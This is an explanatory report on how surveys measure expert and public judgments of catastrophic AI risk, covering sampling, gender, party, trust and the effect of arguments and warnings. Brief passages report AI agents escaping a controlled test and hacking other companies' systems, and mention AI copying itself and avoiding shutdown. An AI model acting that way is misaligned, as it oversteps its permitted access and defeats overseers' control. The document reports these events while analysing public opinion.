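| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors of 2022 papers at five AI conferences or in one journal, in any country |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | US residents who wrote for or presented at any of 21 AI conferences and whose work relates to AI |
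| LEAP | Invited computer scientists, AI industry staff, economists and policy specialists |
| Self-description | Anyone who claims to know a great deal about AI |

Pew's definition of an expert is much broader than ESPAI's. The 21 conferences it drew experts from included leading research meetings, along with the AI in Finance Summit New York, the AI and Big Data Expo and a conference on fairness and accountability. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, senior researcher Brian Kennedy says the team wanted people who study AI's business uses, social impacts and ethics as well as its technical side. That makes sense for a survey about AI in society, but it means a banker who gave a talk on using chatbots may count as an expert in Pew's survey and not in ESPAI's.

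If people count as experts because they say they know a lot about AI, the group is even broader. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 14% of American adults said they knew a great deal about AI, which would be more than 30 million people.

Some results depend little on how a survey defines an expert. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 63% of experts at private companies and 55% of those at universities expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17% of the public. A survey of either group alone would still have shown experts to be much more hopeful than the public.

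University experts distrust AI companies about as much as the public does, while industry experts trust them far more. Pew's overall figure for experts' trust therefore depends on how many from each group replied.

The invitation can also change which experts take part. After few people responded to its first emails, Pew rewrote them to stress the topic and later added a $25 gift card, but ESPAI's team kept the topic vague. Stressing the topic probably attracts people with strong views about AI, who could as easily be enthusiasts as critics. Pew reports a margin of error of 3.1 points for its experts, but it emailed everyone on its list whose address it had, so the more important uncertainty is about who chose to reply.

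Selecting people for their interest in catastrophic risk causes a more predictable problem. Suppose 20% of a profession is seriously worried, and worried members are four times as likely as others to end up in the sample. The share of worried people in the sample is then

(4 × 20) / (4 × 20 + 80) = 50%

The sample makes the profession look evenly split when four-fifths of its members aren't seriously worried. A larger sample chosen the same way would still give 50%, with a smaller margin of error.

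Safety specialists choose their field, survey organizers choose which of them to invite, and only some of those invited answer. These surveys can show what safety specialists think, but not whether learning about AI led them to think it.

### How much of a gap comes from gender

Experts and the public differ in many ways besides expertise. Most AI experts are men, and men in the general public are less concerned about AI than women. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 32% of men and 44% of women were very concerned, compared with 38% of respondents overall.

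Now imagine a group of ordinary adults, with no expertise at all, who are 80% male. If the men and women in it answered like those in the poll, the share who were very concerned would be

0.80 × 32 + 0.20 × 44 ≈ 34%

This group would seem about four points less concerned than the public only because it has more men. If 90% were men, roughly the proportion among the researchers ESPAI invited, 33% would be very concerned. Finding that 34% of AI experts are very concerned would therefore not be evidence that expertise reduces concern.

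Pew Research Center published its results for men and women separately, so its data can show how much this matters in a real comparison.

| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 11% | 46% | 35 points |
| Women | 24% | 55% | 31 points |
| Everyone | 15% | 51% | 36 points |

The gap between experts and the public is nearly as wide within each gender as it is overall. Pew's figures imply that around 70% to 75% of its experts were men. If the public sample had the same share of men, its figure would fall from 51% to about 48%, so gender accounts for roughly three of the 36 points in the gap. Female experts were much less concerned than men in the general public.

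Gender therefore can't explain the large differences in general optimism between experts and the public, but it could fully explain a small difference. It matters less for views on extinction, because men and women were about equally concerned about it in YouGov's April 2026 poll.

Experts' views also differ by gender. Pew Research Center found that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. That 27-point gap is more than three times the gap between industry and university experts. If half of Pew's sample had been women, about 50% of its experts would have been positive instead of 56%. Pew tried to reach groups that are rare in the field, for example by including the meetings of Women in Machine Learning and similar organizations at a leading conference. Sampling only from the main program might have produced a more optimistic result.

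### False experts and chance findings

Pollsters sometimes look for technical experts within a survey of the general public by asking respondents their occupation. This is risky in opt-in panels, where some people click through surveys carelessly to collect a reward. Suppose 10 people in a sample of 1,000 build AI systems, and another 20 say they do, either by mistake or to qualify for more questions. If 20% of the real engineers and 50% of the false ones say they are very concerned, the poll will show 40% of AI engineers as very concerned, twice the correct figure. The same 20 people would hardly affect the result for the full sample.

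Pollsters can catch some of these answers. Pew Research Center checks for people who leave many questions blank or always choose the first or last option, and it removed five respondents from its 2024 public survey. Such checks won't catch people who give plausible but untrue answers.

Even when the experts in a survey are genuine, results for them are imprecise if there are very few. With 50 people in a subgroup, the margin of error is about 14 points even before weighting. Pew Research Center didn't publish separate results for experts who worked at nonprofits, worked in government or were self-employed because it had too few of each. Other pollsters publish results for every subgroup and leave readers to notice how small some of them are.

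More columns also mean more differences that arise by chance. For its question on concern about AI, the Quinnipiac University Poll published results for 20 subgroups, defined by party, gender, education, generation, income and self-rated knowledge. Comparing every pair of subgroups within each of those categories gives 27 comparisons. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the 5% level is

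1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

The 75% figure is approximate because the comparisons overlap, and it covers only one answer to one question. Someone who searches a whole poll for a surprising link between AI worry and education or income will almost certainly find one, and a reader who sees only that result can't tell how many other comparisons found no such link.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 27 comparisons, a gap has to be about 1.6 times its usual margin of error to count. Quinnipiac's 12-point gender gap passes, since its margin is a little over six points. The eight-point drop in strong concern among people who earn over $200,000 doesn't pass, because it is within even the usual margin.

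Researchers can also preregister a study by publishing their planned analysis before they collect the data, as Grace and colleagues did for the 2023 ESPAI survey. Pollsters who publish crosstabs rarely say in advance which differences they expect, so an unexpected gap in one poll is best treated as something to check in the next.

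## Whether arguments and public warnings change judgments

Arguments about catastrophic AI risk can change people's estimates, at least for a few hours. Estimates change most among people new to the subject and hardly at all among those who already know the arguments. The effect of public warnings is harder to measure. After a series of warnings in September 2026, American opinion changed little on the few questions that pollsters had also asked beforehand. Nobody appears to have published figures on whether educated or attentive people changed their views more than others.

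These effects matter because a crosstab can't explain why people who claim more knowledge of AI are more afraid of it. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a late 2024 survey of 1,110 US adults, in which 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% were concerned. They may have learned something that made AI seem more dangerous, or they may have followed the news more closely and heard more warnings from famous scientists and executives, without learning much about AI itself.

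### What each explanation predicts

If learning changes judgments, a good argument should change them no matter who makes it. It should have the most effect on people who haven't heard it before, and the effect should last, because people don't usually unlearn a reason they found convincing.

The rival explanation is that people follow elite cues, which are public statements by leaders, experts or parties that people use as a guide to what to think. Few people can judge a technical argument about AI, so relying on what AI developers believe is a reasonable shortcut. If this explanation is right, who gives a warning matters more than the reasons given, and opinion should shift soon after a prominent warning. When leaders contradict each other, people should divide according to whom they trust.

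It might seem to follow that educated people, who tend to follow the news more, should respond most to warnings. But someone has to hear a warning and then accept it before it can have any effect. For any group,

average change = *r* × *a* × *d*

where *r* is the share who hear the warning, *a* is the share of those who accept it, and *d* is how far they then move. Education may raise *r* and lower *a*, because people who know more also have more reasons to reject what they hear. Suppose 80% of graduates hear a warning and 30% of those accept it, while 50% of other adults hear it and 48% of those accept it. Then 24% of each group has heard and accepted it, and a crosstab by education shows nothing even though the warning worked.

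Warnings also spread through conversation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites research going back to the 1940s which found that voters took their lead mainly from influential people in their communities. Someone who never reads about AI may therefore pick up a warning from a friend who does, which would make the judgments of attentive and inattentive people look more alike.

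In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that 70% of US voters agreed with the statement's wording in a poll that July, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Under the simplest version of the cue explanation, greater exposure alone should increase agreement, but the students agreed less even though they had presumably heard at least as much about the statement as the average voter. This is only a hint, because the two surveys differ in date and method.

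### An evening at Harvard

The best before-and-after figures on arguments come from the same Harvard study. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than other kinds of AI to understand human values. The audience also asked questions.

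About 180 people attended the event. Beforehand, 129 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Afterwards, 113 answered the same question, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

Among those 89, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the middle answer moved up by just one, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Only 35 people changed their answer, 29 of them upward.

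| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The learning explanation predicts this pattern, because an argument has less to teach someone who already knows it. (The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and means very little.)

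Before the event, people who already knew the arguments gave about the same estimates as people who didn't. If hearing the arguments adds 12 points and the effect lasts, people who had heard them earlier should have started higher. The effect may fade within weeks, or people who know the arguments may also have heard good replies to them. Selection could also explain the result, since newcomers who attend a talk with that title are probably more worried than most newcomers. The researchers surveyed people only on the night of the event, so they can't tell these possibilities apart.

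The researchers also had no control group. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously, and merely thinking about disaster for that long might raise their estimates. The researchers could have compared the results with those of a second audience that heard a talk on some other danger and answered the same questions. Soares also coauthored the study of his own talk, which is another reason for caution.

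Attrition probably flattered the result a little. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left early may have been the least impressed. If none of them had changed their minds, the mean rise among everyone who answered the first survey would have been

6.4 × 89 / 129 ≈ 4.4 points

The audience's average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people with only a little familiarity with AI gained the most (0.80 points). The researchers interpret this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but newcomers' greater confidence after one evening doesn't necessarily mean their judgments became more accurate.

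The event could not show whether any change in judgments came from Soares's arguments or from his reputation and the prestige of the university where he spoke. The audience already put the risk at about 50%, so its response is weak evidence of how the general public would respond.

### Headlines

Random assignment addresses the lack of a control group. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes three online experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

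Hoes and Gilardi tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems AI is already causing, and found no support for it. Headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every case.

A headline has room for a claim and perhaps a name, but hardly any argument. Headlines can still raise concern, which suggests that exposure matters even when people learn almost nothing about how AI works. This fits the cue explanation better than the learning explanation, though a headline may also simply remind people that the danger exists.

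The direction of the effect is more useful here than its statistical significance, because even trivial effects can be significant in an experiment this large. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to reach significance. Field's experiment was far too small to detect an effect of that size, so its nonsignificant result doesn't conflict with this one.

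In opinion polls, graduates were more concerned than other people about criminals using AI and, if anything, less concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experimental results are evidence against the explanation that worry about crime crowds out worry about extinction, at least over the few minutes that such an experiment lasts.

### Eight weeks of argument

Much longer exposure to arguments had almost no effect on people who already held firm views. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, all experts in relevant fields, and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The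 median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Measured in odds, that median fell from about 330 times the skeptics' to about 210 times. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they heard.

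This is strong evidence that the two sides don't disagree about AI risk mainly because each lacks information the other has. If they did, 30 to 80 hours of exchange should have closed much of the gap. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the disagreement either, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well.

They did not disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The skeptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives a rough idea of how dangerous each thought such AI would be:

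- skeptics: 0.12 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%
- concerned: 20 / 0.88 ≈ 23%

So almost the whole gap concerned what powerful AI would do this century. Dividing medians is only approximate, but no reasonable correction would change this conclusion. For example, the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

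Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this disagreement to starting assumptions. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. People can't determine which comparison to use from facts about AI.

The information view could still be partly right, because arguments are only one kind of information. The skeptics distrusted long chains of theory but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the best questions the groups found for narrowing their disagreement was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the groups expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions would close only about 5% of the gap.

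Some evidence of this general kind has since appeared, though it isn't quite what the skeptics had asked for. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, notes OpenAI's disclosure over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Asking the same 22 people the original questions again would show whether this disclosure changed their judgments.

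Both groups relied heavily on argument, but they also took cues from other people. For each group, one of the most informative things to learn was whether their own peers had changed their minds about AI risk. This needn't be herd behavior, since a respected colleague's change of mind may be a sign of new evidence.

The project was very small, and the organizers picked people because they disagreed strongly. Anyone whose estimate is still 0.1% or 25% after years of public debate is probably harder to persuade than the average person. The same caveat applies to the 2022 tournament, where the views of experts and superforecasters did not converge. Both results fit the Harvard figures fairly well, because the people there who knew the subject best also changed their views least. Arguments may change people's minds most the first time they hear them.

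### Believing a risk and acting on it

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 US adults to find out which messages about AI risk would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Getting people to act is different from persuading them that a risk is real. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

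Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics" is too strong.

Human extinction was the weakest theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern deaths on a very large scale, but they still drew modest support and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

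The method measures only relative appeal, so a message can rank last and still be persuasive. If a message about jobs would persuade 12% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 10%, the extinction message would rank lower but be almost as useful to a campaigner. Respondents also only said which messages appealed to them and did not sign anything. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected that worry to political action.

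Each theme had three messages, so a single badly written one could greatly lower the theme's average, as a message about AI as a therapist did for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues share the fear of extinction, so they had little reason to want their extinction messages to fail, but other writers might have produced better ones.

They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test didn't examine any of these explanations. It does show that a weak response to a campaign about extinction is poor evidence that people don't believe in the risk. The poll by The Argument shows the same gap between belief and priority, since most voters who expected extinction left AI out of their top two issues.

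### The warnings of September 2026

Events in September 2026 came close to a natural test of whether warnings from prominent people change public judgments. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the dates. A researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, publicly resigned on September 8 over the danger to humanity. The next day his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. On September 12 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and the heads of rival companies agreed with him.

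Most people had heard the warnings, but fewer thought they were sincere. Lange reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on September 20, in which 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. In the Politico poll of September 13–15, which The Express Tribune reported, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

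Two pollsters asked the same question before and after all this, which is necessary to find out whether any of it changed opinion, but neither question was about catastrophe.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |

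The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March. But each poll has a margin of error of about three points, which makes the margin on the change about 4.2 points, so the rise could be due to chance. The Quinnipiac University Poll describes its figure as little changed.

If hearing the news and thinking the speakers sincere were unrelated, about 35% of adults would have done both (0.69 × 0.5). Taken at face value, the three-point rise would then mean that roughly one in 12 of them switched to a negative view of AI, though some already held that view and couldn't switch.

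The best-known polls from those weeks can't show whether opinion changed, because their questions don't seem to have been asked before. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the AP-NORC poll of September 24–28, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

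Different polls don't establish a trend either, because wording alone could explain why the figures rose and then partly fell. In early June, 27% of voters in The Argument's poll called extinction likely. In mid-September, 37% of respondents in Politico's poll called the risk significant or almost certain. In October, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

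Opinion was already shifting before September, which further weakens the test. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less favorable toward AI this year after two years of improving attitudes. A rise between spring and fall might have happened without the warnings. The warnings also coincided with other news that could have frightened people on its own, including the summer's reports of AI agents hacking real companies.

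Leaders also disagreed. ABC News reports that President Trump called the warnings a hoax. The theory predicts that people will divide when cues conflict, and a rise in concern among those who trust the scientists may cancel out a fall among those who trust the president. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern had risen since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives. That comparison covers three years, so it can't isolate the effect of one week.

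British polls from an earlier round of warnings, in 2023, suggest that the measured effect depends on the type of question. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see* (2023) reports that after the statement on extinction, the share of Britons who picked AI from a list of the most likely causes of human extinction rose by ten points. Yet when the British government held a summit on AI safety that fall, only 18% said their first thought about AI was the risk to human survival. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found this share essentially unchanged from its previous survey. Warnings may make people more willing to pick AI from a list of extinction risks without making extinction their first thought about AI. After the 2026 warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* again described Britons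 as more worried.

### Whether educated or attentive people moved more

No published data seem to answer this. The available reports of the September polls don't compare how views changed at different levels of education, and Reuters/Ipsos doesn't say whether the 69% who followed the news changed their views more than the rest. The explanation that educated people worry more because they hear more warnings therefore hasn't been tested on the events best suited to it.

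Ordinary polls would struggle to answer the question even with full crosstabs. Imagine two polls of 1,300 adults, one before the warnings and one after, with 520 graduates and 780 other people in each. For answers near 50%, the margin is about 4.3 points for the graduates and 3.5 for the others. The margin on the difference between the two groups' *changes* is then

√( 2 × (4.3² + 3.5²) ) ≈ 7.8 points

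before any allowance for weighting. If concern rose by five points among graduates and not at all among other people, this pair of polls would probably miss it.

Reinterviewing the same people is more precise, because each person's answer can be compared with their earlier one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center already has a suitable panel. Its February–March and June–July waves both came before the warnings, so a third wave would measure change since September. To separate the effects of learning from those of cues, the center would also have to record each person's education, give a short factual test on AI, and ask which warnings they had heard and from whom.

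## Party, trust and economic interest

Democrats now worry about AI more than Republicans do, which reverses the pattern of 2023. The gap is wide for concern about AI in general and narrower for concern about human extinction. Party explains almost none of the difference between graduates and other people, because the two groups have similar party loyalties. Trust in AI companies and in government has also split along party lines since 2024. Economic interest plausibly explains high earners' enthusiasm about AI, but there is little evidence that it makes them discount the risk of catastrophe.

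### The party gap in 2026

| Answer in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI (Quinnipiac, March) | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI (same poll) | 89% | 78% | 11 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US (Annenberg, June–July) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (same survey) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov, February–March) | 46% | 37% | 9 |
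| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity (Politico, September) | 70% | 60% | 10 |

(The Politico figures are for people who voted for Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in 2024.)

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 42% of independents were very concerned, a share between those of Democrats and Republicans. The 21-point gap between the two parties is wider than the gap between any two education, income, age or gender groups on the same question. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be "somewhat" concerned, so the gap shrinks by about half when the two answers are combined.

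The gap between the parties on extinction is about ten points. For YouGov's question about "a technology", the margin of error on that gap is around seven points after allowing for weighting. The Politico poll found a similar gap when it asked about AI by name. But Landymore (2026) notes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" AI could wipe out humanity were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters. The parties seem to differ in how many people see a moderate or significant risk, but hardly at all in how many are almost certain of it.

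Other dangers divide the parties much more than extinction does. In YouGov's poll, 75% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were concerned about technology's effect on the environment, and there were 26-point gaps on economic inequality and discrimination. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats about moral values (75% against 63%). Extinction isn't a usual concern of either party, which may be why the gap is smaller.

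Most Democrats and most Republicans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). They differed more on the pace of development. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

### A gap that changed direction

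Three years earlier, Republicans were more worried than Democrats. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humankind, compared with 60% of Biden voters (Daily Maverick, 2023). The poll covered 4,415 adults (Gizmodo, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*), so the ten-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Politico's September 2026 poll happened to produce the same two percentages with the parties reversed.

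The two polls asked different questions, and Trump's 2024 voters weren't all the same people as his 2020 voters. Pew's surveys are better evidence of a reversal because Pew repeated its question. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Tech Brew (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the parties were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%. Biały and colleagues cite a 2020 study that also fits this history, in which liberals were more positive about AI than conservatives.

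Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats, while the national total barely changed.

The Washington Times (2026) connects a similar split over AI companies with Trump's return to office and his administration's support for the industry. Republicans may have come to view AI more favorably because their president promotes it, and Democrats less favorably for the same reason. This can't be the whole explanation, because Democratic concern in Pew's surveys rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, when Biden was president. That was three-quarters of the total rise between 2021 and 2025.

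Views on regulation show no sign of a similar reversal. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were already less supportive of government regulation of AI in 2022 and 2023, when Republicans in Pew's surveys were still the more concerned party. The party more worried about AI is therefore not always the one that wants more regulation, although local officials may not share their voters' views.

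The reversal also affects how to read older research. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports regressions in which identifying as a Republican or a Democrat was unrelated to concern about AI, but it was published when the parties' levels of concern were converging. A study with data from 2023 might have found an effect, and one with data from 2026 might have found the opposite effect.

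### Can party explain the education pattern?

Graduates are somewhat more likely than other people to be Democrats, and Democrats are more concerned about AI. Party alone should therefore make graduates look more concerned, even if education has no effect. The size of this effect is

expected gap = Σ (*s*<sub>degree</sub> − *s*<sub>other</sub>) × *c*

where *s* is a party's share of each education group, *c* is the level of concern in that party, and the sum runs over the parties.

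In AIPI's June 2026 poll, degree holders were 38% Democrats, 32% Republicans and 30% independents or something else. Other voters were 34%, 36% and 30%. With the shares who were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, the expected gap is

(0.38 − 0.34) × 49 + (0.32 − 0.36) × 28 + (0.30 − 0.30) × 42 ≈ 0.8 points

Quinnipiac found a gap of only one point in strong concern, so there was almost nothing to explain. Graduates were nine points more likely to be at least somewhat concerned, but by the same calculation, party accounts for only 0.4 points of that gap. To account for all nine, the difference in party shares would have to be about 80 points instead of four.

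Differences in party affiliation should make graduates about 0.4 points more concerned about extinction than non-graduates (0.04 × 9), but in polls they were equally or slightly less concerned.

Party has little to do with differences by education, as responses to one of AIPI's own questions show. When voters were asked about government safety testing of advanced AI models, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported it. Graduates are less often Republican, so party would predict slightly lower support among them, but 65% of degree holders were in favor, compared with 56% of other voters. Excluding unsure answers narrows this education gap from nine points to between six and seven, but degree holders are still more supportive, which party cannot explain.

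The calculation assumes that AIPI's likely voters resemble Quinnipiac's adults, but this matters little. Even if the difference in party shares were 12 points instead of four, party would account for only about 2.5 points of strong concern. The assumption that graduates and non-graduates in the same party are equally concerned matters more, and research on other scientific controversies gives good reason to doubt it.

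### When knowledge strengthens loyalty

In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2012) found that the most scientifically literate people were the most divided along cultural lines about the danger of climate change. The study tested the explanation that the public underestimates this danger because it doesn't understand the science. If that were true, the most scientifically literate people should have been the most concerned, but they weren't.

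The researchers attribute this to incentives. One person's opinion of climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends over it. It therefore makes sense for individuals to believe what the people around them believe, even though everybody would be better off if the public followed the evidence. People with more knowledge and better technical reasoning are better at finding arguments for their own side.

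The same incentive exists for AI, because answering a pollster doesn't make extinction more or less likely. But the incentive only has an effect if an opinion marks someone as a member of a group, and opinions on some scientific topics don't.

Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2017 that education widened the political gap on some topics but not others. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* calls the pattern for climate change and stem cell research a funnel, because the gap between liberals and conservatives grows with education. Nanotechnology was less polarized. *Contested science*, which cites their work, found a similar but smaller difference between topics when participants were given evidence to read. On climate change, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in the direction they already leaned, compared with 8.8% on nanotechnology.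 People with better insight into how they interpret evidence were less likely to polarize, so whether knowledge increases polarization may depend on the type of knowledge.

If AI is like climate change, the party gap should be wider among graduates than among other people. In symbols, this quantity should be positive:

(*D*<sub>degree</sub> − *R*<sub>degree</sub>) − (*D*<sub>other</sub> − *R*<sub>other</sub>)

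where *D* and *R* are the levels of concern among Democrats and Republicans. If AI is like nanotechnology, it should be close to zero.

Ordinary crosstabs can't distinguish the two. The table shows two invented countries with the same party shares as AIPI's poll. In both, 49% of Democrats, 28% of Republicans and 42% of independents are very concerned overall, as in Quinnipiac's poll.

| Very concerned | Education makes no difference | Education widens the gap |
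|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a degree | 49% | 55% |
| Democrats without a degree | 49% | 45% |
| Republicans with a degree | 28% | 22% |
| Republicans without a degree | 28% | 31% |
| Everyone with a degree | 40% | 41% |
| Everyone without a degree | 39% | 39% |

In the second country, the party gap is 33 points among graduates and 14 among everyone else. Yet separate tables by party and by education would show nearly the same figures as in the first country. So education could affect strong concern even though the education gap is tiny, by raising concern among Democrats and lowering it among Republicans by similar amounts.

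No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this for AI, but the data to do so exist. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes a survey of 1,800 Americans that recorded education, left-right political position, and agreement that unchecked AI "could pose existential threats to humanity". The researchers combined that statement with others, including one about job losses, into a single scale, so a test would require the separate answers to the existential-threat statement.

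It would also need a large sample because it compares four groups. In a poll the size of AIPI's, with 1,007 voters, the margin of error on the widening would be about 16 points even before weighting, nearly as large as the 19-point widening in the invented example. With 1,800 people, the margin would be about 12 points.

Pew's surveys are a better source. Pew has asked the same question since 2021, and its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults recorded party and education. With that sample, the margin would be roughly six points before weighting. The reversal between the parties also allows a sharper test. If knowledge strengthens party loyalty, educated Republicans should have been the most concerned group in 2021 and their concern should have fallen fastest afterwards, while educated Democrats moved the other way. If educated people were responding to what they had learned about AI, graduates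 in both parties should have moved in the same direction. Pew's question is about daily life, though, so the result might not apply to judgments of catastrophic risk.

For now, AI looks more like nanotechnology than climate change. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports a spring 2026 survey that asked how Harris would have handled various issues compared with Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought she would have done about the same, compared with only 7% and 6% on immigration. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better at handling AI. People can't easily follow a party line when their party doesn't clearly have one, so any widening of the partisan gap with education is probably still small. It could grow quickly if AI becomes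 a standard campaign issue.

### Trust in companies and government

Trust can change people's risk judgments even when their knowledge of the technology stays the same. Suppose two people think there is a 10% chance that a company will build an AI system capable of catastrophe. One expects the company or the government to stop such a system nine times out of ten, and the other expects this half the time. The first should put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the second at 5%.

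In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows how the parties' confidence has changed.

| Not too much or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
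|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Skepticism of government seems to depend on which party is in power. Republicans were 16 points more skeptical than Democrats under Biden, but Democrats were the more skeptical party under Trump, by 13 points. Anderson and Bishop found in 2025 that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while only 36% trusted the United States to do so, which shows that Democrats haven't turned against regulators in general.

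The split over companies is new, and again the national total hides it. Overall distrust was 59% in both years.

Trust probably accounts for only part of the party gap in concern. In 2026, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to distrust AI companies. Even if distrust made people 50 points more likely to be very concerned, an enormous effect, it would account for only six points of the 21-point gap (0.12 × 50). However, Pew's figures combine people who have a little confidence with people who have none, so Democrats' distrust could also be more intense without this showing in the table.

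Causation may also run the other way, because someone who believes that AI could kill everyone has a reason to distrust the people building it.

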